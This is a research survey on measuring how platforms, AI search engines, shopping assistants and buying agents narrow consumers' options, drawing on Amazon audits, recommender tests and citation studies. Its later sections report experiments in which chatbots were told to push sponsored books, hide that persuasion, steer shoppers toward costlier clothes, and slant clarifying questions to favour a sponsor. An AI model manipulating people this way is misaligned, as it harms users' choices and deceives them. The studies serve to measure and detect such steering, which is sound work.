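Researchers can measure what a filter does to people's options by running an experiment that splits shoppers into groups at random and changes what one group sees. If they can't change the site, they can audit it by recording what it shows and checking whether factors such as price and quality explain the selection. Much of the best evidence from both methods concerns Amazon, which runs a marketplace and also sells its own brands there.

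### Hiding Amazon's own brands

Farronato, Fradkin and MacKay (2025), in *Vertical Integration and Consumer Choice*, used a browser extension called Webmunk that could remove products from Amazon's pages before shoppers saw them. They recruited American adults through Facebook adverts between June and October 2023. Participants had to shop on Amazon at least two or three times a month, and to do most of their online shopping on a computer. The extension assigned each person to one of three groups at random:

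- The control group saw Amazon as usual.
- The "Hide Amazon" group saw no Amazon brands, such as Amazon Basics or Solimo, in search results.
- The "Hide Random" group lost as many products as there were Amazon brands on the page, but the extension picked them at random.

The remaining products moved up to fill the gaps. The third group shows whether people choose differently because Amazon's brands are missing or only because the list is shorter.

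Each participant put six products on a wishlist, picking from 23 categories such as batteries, socks and pain relievers. Four of the categories were personal care products, for which Amazon had no brands at the time, and hiding Amazon's brands made no difference there, as expected. To give people a reason to choose carefully, the researchers bought one in three participants a product from their wishlist and gave them whatever was left of $50 as a gift card. The extension then kept running for eight weeks of ordinary browsing. 1,579 people completed the wishlist and 903 finished the study.

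The table shows what people chose in the other 19 categories.

| Products chosen | Control | Hide Amazon | Hide Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon brands | 9% | 2% | 10% |
| Major brands | 43% | 47% | 42% |
| Average price | $21.16 | $20.58 | $20.67 |
| Average star rating | 4.60 | 4.60 | 4.60 |
| Average number of reviews | 27,718 | 19,085 | 26,024 |

A few people in the Hide Amazon group still chose Amazon brands, because the extension didn't hide them in places such as past orders. Otherwise, the group chose products similar to the control group's, but with fewer reviews. The substitutes may have been less popular or worse, but Amazon can also get more reviews for its own brands by displaying them prominently and asking buyers to review them.

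Hiding Amazon's brands didn't make people search more either. The control group averaged 1.9 searches per category and opened 2.4 product pages, and neither figure changed by more than 0.1 when the brands were hidden. Amazon's share of visits to shopping sites stayed at about 54% over the eight weeks. Satisfaction was similar too, although only 158 people rated a product they had received. Searches in the control group returned an average of 89 products, and hiding Amazon's brands removed only seven or eight of them, so most people still had plenty of similar options.

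### What the demand model adds

The experiment recorded what people chose, but not how much they would have minded losing an option. To estimate that, Farronato and colleagues fitted a demand model to the choices. The model predicts how much each person likes each product from its price, rating, delivery, brand and position on the page. It then uses the log-sum to value the whole set of products that appeared on the pages, and converts the result into dollars of consumer surplus. Farronato and colleagues call this the consideration set, but "presented set" is more accurate, since the median set has 57 products and hardly anyone considers that many.

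| Simulated change | Consumer surplus per search | Change |
|---|---|---|
| None | $3.23 | |
| Remove Amazon's brands and let other sellers change their prices | $3.06 | −5.4% |
| Remove Amazon's brands but keep prices fixed | $3.08 | −4.8% |
| Remove the same number of products at random | $3.14 | −3.0% |
| Move Amazon's brands down six places | $3.22 | −0.3% |

These figures come from the September 2025 version of the paper. The August version by Farronato and colleagues put the main loss at 5.5%, as did a seminar abstract by Mackay (2026). About a tenth of the loss comes from higher prices. The rest comes mainly from some people losing products they preferred, even though Amazon's brands weren't especially popular on average. In a survey, participants would have paid $1.75 less for an Amazon version of a $25 product. But parents and previous buyers of Amazon brands valued these brands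 more than others did. The loss was largest for batteries and smallest for moisturisers.

The size of the loss depends on several assumptions. It is measured with a log-sum, which counts the removal of a near-duplicate as a loss even if nobody would notice. Removing products at random produces a 3.0% loss, so only the other 2.4 percentage points are specific to Amazon's brands.

The model also assumes that a 1% price rise cuts a product's sales by about 5% on average, a figure based on sellers' reported profit margins. This figure couldn't have come from participants' choices, because the paper's coefficients imply that they were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose a more expensive product when its other recorded features were the same. Halving the assumed sensitivity would roughly double the loss in dollars but barely change the percentage.

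Participants had to choose something from Amazon, so the experiment couldn't measure how many would otherwise have bought elsewhere or bought nothing. Farronato and colleagues estimated this from the share of visits that went to other shopping sites.

The model estimated a loss in all 19 categories. It could have estimated a gain, because if Amazon had been putting poor products at the top, removing them would have moved better ones up. This makes the direction of the effect more believable than its exact size.

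Regulators worry that platforms put their own products first. Amazon's brands appeared about six places higher than products with similar visible features, but moving them down six places in the simulation did not benefit shoppers overall. Shoppers who like these brands benefit from finding them quickly, and this slightly outweighs the inconvenience to everyone else of scrolling past them. The simulation doesn't cover possible later effects, such as rival sellers improving their products because more people see them.

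Farronato and colleagues acknowledge that their volunteers were frequent Amazon shoppers using computers, and that eight weeks may be too short for people to change where they shop. In the simulations, only prices adjust, so no new products appear. Andrey Fradkin, one of the three researchers, became an Amazon employee in August 2025, but they say they had completed the research before then.

### Whether Amazon ranks its own brands too high

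For *Self-Preferencing at Amazon*, Farronato, Fradkin and MacKay (2023) recorded 3,019 real searches by 184 people. Amazon's brands appeared about six places higher than other products in the same search. Whether that lead is unfair depends on which products count as comparable. The lead fell to about four places after the researchers controlled for price, reviews, delivery, availability and how well the product matched the search. Paid adverts led by six to seven places. Four places can matter because shoppers stopped at the first page in 72% of searches and saw only about half the products on a full page.

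Jürgensmeier and Skiera (2024), in *Measuring Self-Preferencing on Digital Platforms*, found almost no favouritism on Amazon's German, French and British sites. They used data from about a million automated searches a day to measure each product's visibility, defined as its share of the expected clicks on all unpaid search positions across the site.

The first study followed products that Amazon and other sellers supplied at different times. Visibility was significantly higher when Amazon was the seller in only one of eight samples, French best-sellers, where the difference was 4.9%. The second study compared each of 749 Amazon Basics products with up to five similar products from other sellers' own brands. The Amazon Basics products were 46% to 50% less visible than their characteristics would predict.

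The raw gap in the second study was only about 10%. The controls, which included sales and the number of reviews, account for most of the rest. Amazon Basics products sold better than their rivals and had more than four times as many reviews, so the model predicted that they would be much more visible than they were. The earlier American audit also controlled for reviews, but it had no data on sales.

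Controlling for sales can hide favouritism. Suppose a site puts its own kettle first and an identical rival kettle tenth. The site's kettle sells more because more people see it, so an auditor who controls for sales will conclude that its sales justify its position. But an auditor who ignores sales may mistake a popular kettle for a favoured one. To distinguish favouritism from popularity, the auditor needs to know how well each kettle would sell from the same position.

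The hiding experiment helps with this because removing products moved others up the page at random, so the researchers could estimate how much a product's position affects its sales and how much shoppers like the product itself. After they accounted for that appeal, Amazon's brands still ranked about five places too high, compared with six before. Popularity therefore seems to explain only a small part of the lead, at least for these American shoppers.

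Both audits could still be right, because they covered different countries and years and measured different things. A product can rank near the top of the few searches that return it and still have low visibility across the site. Jürgensmeier and Skiera also left out paid positions, where Amazon Basics products were 2.9 times as visible as their rivals. Visibility across the site is the better measure for studying lost options, because it falls when a search leaves a product out. The American audit covered only products that a search had returned.

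### The Buy Box

Several sellers often offer the same product on Amazon, and Amazon's software decides which seller's offer appears in the Buy Box, the panel on the product page that holds the purchase buttons. *Antitrust, Amazon, and Algorithmic Auditing* (Dash, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) cites an industry estimate that more than 80% of sales go through this panel.

One audit recorded over 70,000 contests for Amazon's Buy Box in India, the US, Germany and France. Amazon (or, in India, an affiliated seller) won more than 80% of the contests it entered. At least one rival had offered a lower price in a quarter of those wins in the US and India, about 14% in Germany and 12% in France.

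Picking Amazon's offer over a cheaper one doesn't prove favouritism, since buyers may trust Amazon more. Dash and colleagues therefore showed 200 people the four cheapest offers for products where the software had picked Amazon even though its price wasn't the lowest. Participants preferred Amazon's offer 31% of the time, while the software had picked it more than 80% of the time for the same products. The gap is large, but the participants weren't spending their own money. The 31% also doesn't describe products in general, because the study used only products for which Amazon wasn't the cheapest.

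This result doesn't contradict Jürgensmeier and Skiera's first study, which took the Buy Box winner as given and tested whether a product then ranked higher in search. That study could have found no favouritism in search even if Amazon had won every Buy Box unfairly.

The Buy Box audit also shows that control variables can reflect the platform's own decisions. Amazon strikes out some bad reviews of sellers who use its warehouses, such as those that only complain about delivery, and leaves them out of the seller's rating. In every country, it had struck out more than half of these sellers' reviews with three stars or fewer, but none for sellers who handled their own deliveries. An auditor who controls for seller ratings therefore treats the effects of this policy as differences in quality. Jürgensmeier and Skiera controlled for seller ratings and gave Amazon a perfect score because it has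 no rating. Their conclusions didn't change when they tried lower scores.

A seller that loses the Buy Box stays in the buyer's feasible set, because another page lists all the offers. But if most buyers just use the button in front of them, they never consider the other offers.

### Range per person and range across all users

Experiments with recommenders often report that a new version increased diversity. This can mean that each person saw a wider range of items, or that different people saw different items. Suppose two letting sites each show three homes to three renters. The first shows every renter the same flat, house and bungalow, while the second shows one renter three flats, another three houses and the third three bungalows.

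| | Site 1 | Site 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First renter sees | A studio, a suburban flat and a shared room | Three studios |
| Second renter sees | The same three homes | Three suburban flats |
| Third renter sees | The same three homes | Three shared rooms |
| Different homes shown across all renters | 3 | 9 |
| Kinds of home each renter sees | 3 | 1 |
| Concentration index | 0.33 | 0.11 |

The concentration index (the Herfindahl–Hirschman index) adds up the squares of each home's share of all displays, so a lower number means displays are more spread out. Site 2 looks much more diverse by this measure, but each of its renters can choose from only one kind of home.

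*Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) reports both types of measure for Netflix. Over 60 days in early 2025, some of 8.5 million subscribers kept the existing recommender while the rest received each improvement as Netflix released it. Across all users, the improvements reduced the concentration index by 5.7% for recommendations and by 1.2% for what people played. The average subscriber also played 1.2% more distinct titles.

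The range therefore grew in both senses, but only slightly for each person, and partly because people watched more. The count per person covers titles played, not titles shown. Most of the gains went to moderately popular titles, while the least popular half of the catalogue gained very little. The baseline was Netflix's own slightly older recommender, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would find a wider range without a recommender. Netflix employed all six authors.

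*Controlled Personalization in Legacy Media Online Services* (Holzleitner, Leitner and colleagues, 2025) describes a test with about 58,000 subscribers to the Norwegian newspaper Aftenposten in December 2023. For half of them, a prediction of the reader's interests made up 20% of each article's ranking score. The paper reports that personalisation made reading more diverse and less concentrated on popular articles.

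The greater diversity doesn't mean that each reader had more articles to choose from. The personalised group saw about 563,000 article displays, compared with 641,000 for a control group of the same size. Clicks barely changed (339,000 against 336,000), so the click rate rose from about 52% to 60%, mostly because there were fewer displays. Perhaps readers found what they wanted sooner and stopped scrolling, which would be a benefit. The data also leave out every article that nobody clicked during the test, so they can't be used to measure how much of the newspaper went unseen. Three of the six authors work for Schibsted, which owns Aftenposten.

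A wider range of options is of little use if people can't get the ones they see. Workers on Timee, a Japanese app for one-off shifts, save jobs they like and get a message when a shift comes up. The app's recommender used to suggest the jobs workers were most likely to save, but many of these rarely had shifts available. Sekiya, Otani and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Recommendation Exposure and Favorite Lists*, tested a version that gave more space to jobs with unfilled shifts.

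Timee used the new version in Aomori prefecture for a month in early 2026 and kept the old one in nearby Iwate. In Aomori, fewer active jobs went almost unseen, workers saw the same job less often, and more of them got shifts. The range of jobs seen thus improved both across users and for individual workers. Because the test compared only two prefectures, however, a local event such as heavy snow could explain some of the difference. Two Timee employees co-wrote the paper.

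The average number of options can also hide the fact that some people get none. In a 2023 French experiment, researchers planned to recommend ten vacancies to each job seeker. With the scoring method the public employment service already used, 15.4% of job seekers got no recommendations and 49% got fewer than ten, according to *A Job I Like or a Job I Can Get* (2026). An evaluator should therefore report how many people have very few options as well as the average.

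### Which lost options each design can detect

An option can disappear before any ranking takes place. In 2018, Apple and Amazon agreed to restrict which other sellers could offer Apple products on Amazon. In a preliminary draft of *Demand Steering and Market Selection*, Li and Shakhgildyan (2026) find that the number of sellers then fell by nearly 90% and the number of products by more than half. Most of the loss came from older models and smaller sellers. An audit of search rankings would miss this kind of loss, since an auditor in 2019 could have found that Amazon ranked the remaining iPads fairly. To detect it, researchers need records from before the change or a catalogue from another source.

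Usage logs are weak evidence of demand for options that remain on the platform but that the recommender hardly ever shows. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) studied a short-video app that tried to help people sleep. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the app raised the ranking of videos in which celebrities told viewers to go to bed. Late-night use rose by 14.75%, and overall use stayed higher for weeks after the campaign ended.

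Luo and colleagues propose that the recommender had been showing some users too little celebrity content and learned from the campaign that they liked it. Watching more videos at 3 a.m. isn't evidence that the users were better off. But the result suggests that a platform can overlook demand for content it already has, and that showing this content to people at random can reveal the demand.

| Design | Lost options it can detect | Lost options it can miss |
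|---|---|---|
| Hide options from a random group | Options the platform currently shows, including whether people find substitutes | Options the platform already leaves out |
| Audit the rankings | Options that rank below comparable ones | Options the search never returns, unless the audit has an outside list |
| Compare two versions of a recommender | Options that one version shows less than the other | Options that both versions leave out |
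| Compare a platform before and after a change in its rules | Options that leave the platform altogether | Options that were already missing before the change |
| Promote rarely shown options to a random group | Options that people want but seldom see | Options that nobody thinks to promote |

Researchers could reverse the hiding experiment to find out what shoppers lose when Amazon's search leaves products out. They would take a list of products from an outside source, find the ones a search omits, and use a browser extension to insert some of them into the results for a random group of shoppers. If shoppers bought the inserted products more often than other products in the same positions, the search would have been leaving out options they wanted.

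## Measuring which options AI search and shopping assistants show

The Amazon audits compared products on a results page, but an answer from an AI search engine or shopping assistant usually both mentions products or ideas and cites websites. Most audits count the websites, because web addresses are easier to match than product names. Each website is an option for someone choosing what to read, but the websites are only a rough guide to the options for someone choosing what to buy, since ten reviews may all recommend the same phone.

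### How many pages an answer cites

Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines*, sent 55,936 queries to six AI search engines and to Google and Bing. Most queries came from subjects trending in the US in July and August 2025. On average, an AI answer cited 4.3 pages, while a page of ordinary search results listed 10.3.

Other audits found more mixed results. In September 2025, *Characterizing Web Search in the Age of Generative AI* (Kirsten, Grosse Perdekamp and colleagues, 2025) ran 4,706 queries on politics, science, shopping and other subjects through Google's ordinary search and five AI systems. *Answer Bubbles* (Huang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) used 11,000 questions that people had typed into Google. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (Grossman, Smith and colleagues, 2026) ran 11,500 queries, ranging from shopping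 keywords to debate questions, on 7 and 8 December 2025. The table includes AI Overviews, the generated summaries that Google places above its ordinary results.

| Audit | AI system | Pages per answer | Pages in ordinary results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Six AI search engines | 4.3 | 10.3 |
| Huang and colleagues | GPT-4o mini with web search | 3 (median) | 9 to 10 |
| Kirsten and colleagues | GPT-4o, free to decide whether to search | Under 1 | 10 |
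| Kirsten and colleagues | Google AI Overviews | 9 | 10 |
| Kirsten and colleagues | Perplexity Sonar | 14 | 10 |
| Grossman and colleagues | Google AI Overviews | 9.2 | 8.8 |
| Grossman and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9.7 | 8.8 |

Some of the disagreement comes from how researchers treat answers without citations. Zhang and colleagues include them, and in their data Gemini cited nothing in 38% of its answers and Grok in 82%. Grossman and colleagues exclude them, which raises the average.

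An AI answer can also cite more sources than users see. Google shows only three of an AI Overview's sources until the user asks for the rest. Huang and colleagues also cite a Pew Research Center study in which people clicked a source inside an AI summary in only 1% of visits.

Google's AI Overviews sit above the ordinary results, so the page offers at least as many links as before, but people use fewer of them. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) cites a randomised field experiment in which the overviews cut clicks on ordinary results by 38% without making users more satisfied. The drop in clicks hardly matters to someone checking a date, but someone comparing medical treatments may miss options they would have found by clicking.

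### Different pages or fewer pages

Researchers usually compare two lists by their Jaccard overlap, which is the number of items the lists share divided by the number of distinct items in either list. Schulte and colleagues used it to compare lists of brands. Suppose an ordinary search lists homes 1 to 5, and an assistant gives one of the answers below.

| Assistant's list | Homes on both lists | Distinct homes | Overlap | Homes added | Homes left out |
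|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 0.20 | 0 | 4 |
| 1, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 1 | 9 | 0.11 | 4 | 4 |
| 1, 6 to 13 | 1 | 13 | 0.08 | 8 | 4 |

The overlap is low whether the assistant shows fewer homes than the search, the same number, or more, and it is highest for the assistant that adds no homes. A low overlap is therefore evidence that the options differ, but it doesn't establish whether there are fewer of them. An evaluator who wants to know that should report how many options the assistant adds and how many it leaves out.

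In Grossman and colleagues' data, the average overlap with Google's ordinary results was 0.18 for AI Overviews and 0.16 for Gemini. Each list had about nine pages, so an AI Overview and the ordinary results typically shared about three pages, and each had about six that the other lacked. For shopping keywords, both overlaps fell to 0.08. Randomness explains only part of these differences, because repeating a query produced overlaps between the two runs of 0.78 for ordinary search, 0.66 for AI Overviews and 0.46 for Gemini.

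Ordinary search engines can also have low overlap with each other, though. Grossman and colleagues compared Google with Bing on 100 queries, using an overlap measure that gives more weight to the top of each list. The overlap was 0.14 between Google's and Bing's ordinary results, and 0.23 between Google's results and its AI Overviews. By this measure, someone who switched from Google to Bing would have seen a larger change than someone who read the AI Overview instead of the results below it.

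Requests for rankings, such as the most reliable smartphones, produce especially low overlaps. *Navigating the Shift* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared the websites that AI systems cited for 1,000 such requests with the websites in Google's top ten. The average overlap ranged from 4.0% for GPT-4o to 15.2% for Perplexity, and for more than half the requests GPT-4o cited none of Google's top ten. Short citation lists can't fully explain overlaps this low, because an assistant that cited only three websites, all from Google's top ten, would have an overlap of 30%.

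### Which websites AI search adds and leaves out

AI systems often cite websites that most people would not reach through ordinary search. Kirsten and colleagues found that 53% of the websites in AI Overviews were missing from Google's top ten results for the same query, and 27% were missing from the top 100. Xu and colleagues ran 55,393 trending queries between 13 March and 21 April 2026 and found a smaller share, 29.8%, missing from the first page. Across all the queries in Zhang and colleagues' audit, 37% of websites appeared only in AI answers, 38% in both AI answers and ordinary results, and the remaining quarter only in ordinary results. This comparison somewhat favours AI answers, because six AI engines have more chances than two search engines to cite an unusual website.

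AI systems leave out some websites that shoppers might particularly want. Gemini never cited Consumer Reports, Yelp or Tripadvisor in Grossman and colleagues' tests, because these sites block the crawler that Google uses for Gemini. When Chen and colleagues classified the sources for 300 consumer electronics queries, forums and social media made up 34% of Google's results, 8% of GPT-4o's citations and 1% of Claude 4.5 Sonnet's. For queries from people ready to buy, brands' own websites made up 52% to 68% of the AI systems' citations. A shopper who wants to read other buyers' complaints could well be worse off, even with a longer list of sources.

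A system can draw on many websites overall and still show each person only a few. Zhang and colleagues measured concentration with the Gini index, which is 0 if every website gets an equal share of citations and approaches 1 if a few websites get nearly all of them. All six AI engines scored lower than Google and Bing, although their answers had fewer sources on average. Other AI search products may behave differently. *Auditing Source Exposure in Baidu and Google AI Search* (2026) found that Baidu's Chinese AI overviews displayed fewer websites than Google's and were considerably more concentrated.

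Overlap also depends on whether researchers compare the answers to each query or the totals across all queries. Huang and colleagues listed the 100 websites that each system cited most often, and the lists for AI Overviews and ordinary Google results had an overlap of 68%. This is compatible with Grossman and colleagues' figure of 0.18, because the two systems can cite many of the same websites overall and still cite different pages for a particular query.

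### Whether the answers cover as much

A system can cite fewer pages without covering fewer ideas. Kirsten and colleagues used a language-model tool to identify the main concepts in the search outputs for each query, then calculated the share of those concepts that each system mentioned. The averages ranged from 0.71 for GPT-4o, which usually cited nothing, to 0.78 for Gemini. Ordinary search also averaged 0.78 and usually covered most of the concepts within its first five results.

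The averages don't show that AI search does worse on unclear queries, such as "what is an example of inequality?" Among the queries on which the systems agreed least, ordinary search covered 67% of the concepts, AI Overviews 55% and GPT-4o 48%. A range of interpretations is most useful for these queries. The comparison also understates what ordinary search offers, because it counts only titles and snippets, and users could find more concepts by opening the pages.

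A single answer can also hide disagreement between sources and instability in the AI system's own answers. For questions with a yes, no or mixed answer, all ten ordinary search results took the same position only 16% of the time. The AI systems gave a mixed answer 26% of the time and otherwise chose a side. When Kirsten and colleagues repeated the questions five minutes later, with the systems' adjustable randomness turned down, 9% to 27% of the answers changed position, depending on the system.

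### Combining four engines

People can get more sources by asking several engines. Tannenbaum (2026), in *Scoring With the Engine*, compared the pages that ChatGPT, Copilot, Google and Perplexity cited on 6 June 2026. For ten prompts that had results from all four, the engines together cited an average of 43.4 different pages per prompt, while the engine with the longest list cited 18.8. The combined list was 2.43 times as long as the longest single list, averaged across the prompts.

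With four engines, the ratio can't exceed four, and it reaches four only if their lists are equally long and share no pages. Here the lists shared almost no pages, but Copilot's was short and ChatGPT's was long. The overlap between two lists was 0.007, compared with an expected 0.127 if the engines had picked at random from all the pages any of them cited.

The test was very small, and all its prompts concerned software for tracking how brands appear in AI search. Tannenbaum founded Aiso Boost, which sells such software, and has an interest in showing that customers need to monitor several engines. The test counts exact web addresses, so two articles recommending the same product count as two sources. Four engines therefore cited 2.43 times as many pages, but not necessarily 2.43 times as many products.

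Different sources can lead to the same products. For instance, when Malthouse and colleagues measured brand recommendation probability, models from three companies named the same five makers of cordless drills. An audit of shopping assistants should record the products they recommend as well as the sources they cite.

*If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues, 2026) examined the products and websites that ChatGPT, Gemini and Google showed in response to 117 product questions people had previously asked chatbots. In September 2026, the researchers submitted each question three times to each service, from fresh or logged-out sessions in the Netherlands. Repeating a question often changed the recommended products. The websites displayed by ChatGPT and Gemini overlapped by only 5.4% on average, and the two had no websites in common in 76.7% of comparisons.

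They also recorded how each system presented the products. ChatGPT stated a preference in the first person, such as "my pick", in 79% of the answers that recommended something, compared with 7% for Gemini and 2% for AI Overviews. ChatGPT also called some product the best in 73% of these answers, compared with 43% for Gemini and 48% for AI Overviews. Two assistants could therefore list the same five phones and get the same score under any of the counting rules, even if one left the choice to the user and the other picked one phone and treated the other four as secondary.

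### What shoppers do after the answer

To find out whether people act on such recommendations, Iannelli and Ai defined product follow-through as the share of answers naming a specific product at a store that lead the shopper to open that product's page there within 24 hours. They calculated it from linked records of AI conversations and retailer visits for July to October 2026. The main analysis covers shoppers who hadn't visited the store in the previous week and hadn't named it themselves.

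Follow-through was 2.07%, compared with 0.02% for the same people in earlier weeks. The paper's 44% figure is much higher because it counts only days on which shoppers opened a product page at the named store. The researchers detected no response to most answers. About 4.7 of every 100 answers led to a visit to any product page at the named store, and 2.07 of those visits, or 44%, included the product from the answer.

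The corresponding figure was only 1.5% for products from someone else's answer about the same store and category in the same month, which suggests that the products' popularity alone doesn't explain the visits. An earlier five-month period gave similar figures, 42% and 1.2%.

The shoppers viewed two or more products in 31.4% of their visits after an answer from the assistant, compared with 26.2% of their other visits. Much of the increase seems to come from views of the named product, since the share of visits with at least two products the assistant hadn't named was unchanged. Still, the figures show no sign that the recommendation made people look at fewer alternatives once they reached the store. They don't cover whether it stopped some people from visiting a different store, which it may have done.

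The study is observational, which is its main limitation apart from Iannelli and Ai's commercial interest in AI visibility and the undisclosed panel size. Some shoppers may have decided what they wanted before asking, although only 8% of the matching products had come up in the shopper's own messages. As a better test, Iannelli and Ai suggest having the assistant pick at random from several suitable products and then seeing which ones people visit.

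Follow-through measures how much an assistant influences people's choices, not whether people benefit from them. An assistant that named one poor product and left out nine good ones could score very well if people trusted it.

### Persuasion and spending

An assistant can steer a choice without removing any options. For *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) ran two experiments in which they asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose an e-book to receive. Some used a search page, and others talked to a chatbot running one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers randomly selected a fifth of the books to treat as sponsored.

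| How the system promoted the sponsored books | People who chose one | Accuracy at identifying promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page ranked them near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot showed them first, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade people to choose them | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
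| Chatbot tried to persuade while hiding that it was doing so | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Anyone who noticed no bias received an accuracy score of zero. Placement alone had little effect, and the chatbot's persuasion accounted for most of the difference. Compared with the search page, persuasion led about half of the people who would otherwise have picked an unsponsored book to pick a sponsored one. The labels reduced the effect by only 5.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant.

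It is less clear whether the persuasion harmed anyone. Participants could swap their book for $1, and between 30% and 39% of each group kept it, with no significant differences between groups. Salvi and colleagues infer that people in the persuasion groups valued their choices as much as others did. But most people in every group preferred the dollar, so the test may not be sensitive enough to detect whether persuaded people ended up with books that suited them less. After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share keeping their book fell by about five percentage points in the persuasion groups and barely changed in the search group.

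*AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) avoids this problem with an experiment in which people chose between two virtual index funds, one of which was strictly better for everyone. A chatbot promoting the better fund raised the share of people who chose it by over 20 percentage points. A chatbot promoting the worse fund lowered that share by almost 30 points, and telling people that the chatbot came from a bank with an interest in their choice didn't weaken the effect. Both funds were available throughout, so the set would get the same score under the indirect utility rule whichever fund the chatbot promoted.

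An assistant's advice can affect spending through both the items it lists and how it describes them. *The price of advice* (Zac and Gal, 2025) describes a laboratory experiment in which 265 participants shopped for clothing on Amazon with €15 each and kept whatever they didn't spend. Some used ordinary search, and others got advice from ChatGPT, Gemini or a version of ChatGPT instructed to steer them toward more expensive items. People with AI advice spent more, and the increase was largest with the customised version, at over €1 on average. The items they bought did not have better customer ratings.

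Zac and Gal attribute the extra spending partly to persuasive language and partly to the products shown, because the assistants favoured established brands over Amazon's best-sellers. The clearest evidence of steering comes from a chatbot instructed to steer shoppers, so it shows what a seller could do more than what ordinary assistants do. Customer ratings are also a crude measure of a T-shirt's quality. An evaluator could check for this kind of loss by recording the cheapest suitable item on each list, since a list of five premium shirts may have nothing for someone who cares mainly about price, despite the number of options.

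### Steering with a question

An assistant can also influence a recommendation by choosing what to ask. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found clarifying questions in 82% of ChatGPT's product recommendations and in over 90% of those from Gemini and AI Overviews. In Li (2026), *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel*, a simulated assistant uses such a question to favour a sponsor. One example involves two pairs of headphones, both within the shopper's budget.

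| Headphones | Price | Comfort | Battery life | A feature the assistant doesn't ask about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 103 | 4 | 6 | 9 |
| B | 114 | 10 | 6 | 4 |

The assistant asks whether comfort or battery life matters more. The first shopper gives the unmentioned feature 68% of the weight, comfort 22% and battery life 10%. The second gives comfort 68%, the unmentioned feature 22% and battery life 10%. Both truthfully answer "comfort", and the recommender picks B for both. After a small deduction for price, B is worth 0.80 to the second shopper and A 0.53, but to the first shopper B is worth 0.52 and A 0.76.

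Nothing in the conversation distinguishes the two shoppers, so an auditor reading it could not tell which of them had received bad advice. The recommender need not be biased either. In Li's simulation, a separate model made the recommendation with no information about which product had a sponsor.

Li tested 40 cases with each type of question. With neutral questions, the recommender picked the sponsored product 40% of the time. Nothing changed when Li told the questioning model that the platform would benefit from a sale but asked the model to stay helpful. When Li told it to ask about the sponsored product's main strength and avoid the rival's, the share rose to 70%. The shopper ended up worse off than with neutral questions in 12 cases and better off in none. The average loss was 0.055 on a scale where the best headphones in the example scored about 0.8.

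The shoppers were simulated, every case had the same simple structure, and the harmful version followed explicit instructions. The simulation is therefore evidence that selective questioning can work, but not that any company does it. Li had another model judge 20 of the conversations with slanted questions. The model rated all 20 recommendations as consistent with what the shopper had said, but in every case it also flagged that the question had missed the main trade-off between the products. An evaluator trying to detect selective questioning should therefore keep the assistant's questions along with its recommendations, and check whether the questions cover the features on which the products differ most.

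## Measuring which options AI agents leave out when they choose for people

An evaluator can score the list when an assistant recommends five phones, but may have only a receipt when an agent buys one. To find out what else the agent could have bought, the evaluator needs a log of the phones the agent found, opened, compared and rejected before paying. An option can drop out at any of these steps, and the remedy depends on which one.

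### Logging the search

Suppose a renter who cares most about price asks an agent to pick a home from the original example. The log might look like this.

| Stage | Homes | Best home for this renter |
|---|---|---|
| Open to the renter | s1 to s5, t, h | h, 9 |
| Found in the agent's search | s1 to s5, t | s1 or s2, 5 |
| Opened | s1, s3, t | s1, 5 |
| Compared | s3, t | s3, 4 |
| Chosen | s3 | s3, 4 |

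The first row has to come from an independent catalogue, because an agent can't log a home it never found. The other rows come from the agent's search results, page visits and messages. Opening a page and comparing it with others are separate steps, since an agent may accept one offer before it reads the next. The log should include any reasons the agent gives for rejecting a home, but these are weaker evidence than its actions, because they may not match what determined the choice.

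### Shops that shut agents out

A shop can keep its products out of an agent's options by blocking the agent. In November 2025, Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity over Comet, a browser whose agent could shop on Amazon for its users. Blocking also affects information. Several review sites were missing from Gemini's citations because of blocking.

Suppose five shops sell a suitable kettle, but two block the agent. One of the blocked shops has the cheapest kettle, at £30. The agent buys the best one it can reach, for £38. The shopper pays £8 more than necessary, but a reviewer would find no mistake in a log of the agent's choices.

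An evaluator can detect shops that block AI agents by sending an agent and a person with an ordinary browser to the same shops on the same day. The record should distinguish between shops that refused the agent, shops where it hit a technical failure, and shops it never tried. Shops may have good reasons for blocking agents, such as preventing fraud, and shoppers can still visit them without the agent. Blocking therefore matters most to people who have stopped shopping for themselves. If the agent reports that two shops blocked it, these people have a chance to look for themselves.

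### Few contacts, and worse results from longer lists

Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, built a simulated market in which agents for customers deal with agents for businesses. A customer's agent can search, send messages, receive offers and pay, so the simulation records every stage. In the restaurant version, each customer wants one to three dishes and one or two amenities, such as parking. The customer's gain from an order is:

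gain = V × F − P

V is what a suitable meal is worth to the customer, which the researchers set at twice its average price. F is 1 if the order meets every requirement and 0 otherwise, and P is the price paid. If the dishes cost $12 on average, the customer gains $13 from a suitable $11 meal and loses $9 on a $9 meal from a restaurant without the required parking.

One test varied the number of search results in a market with 100 customers and 300 restaurants. When the number rose from 3 to 100, customers' total gain fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so its result may understate its ability. Any measure that values a list by its best option would rate the longer list at least as high as the shorter one, provided the longer list included the same three results.

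Most models contacted only a small fraction of the businesses they found, and longer lists didn't lead them to contact more. Gemini 2.5 Flash did contact more as the list grew, but that didn't improve its results.

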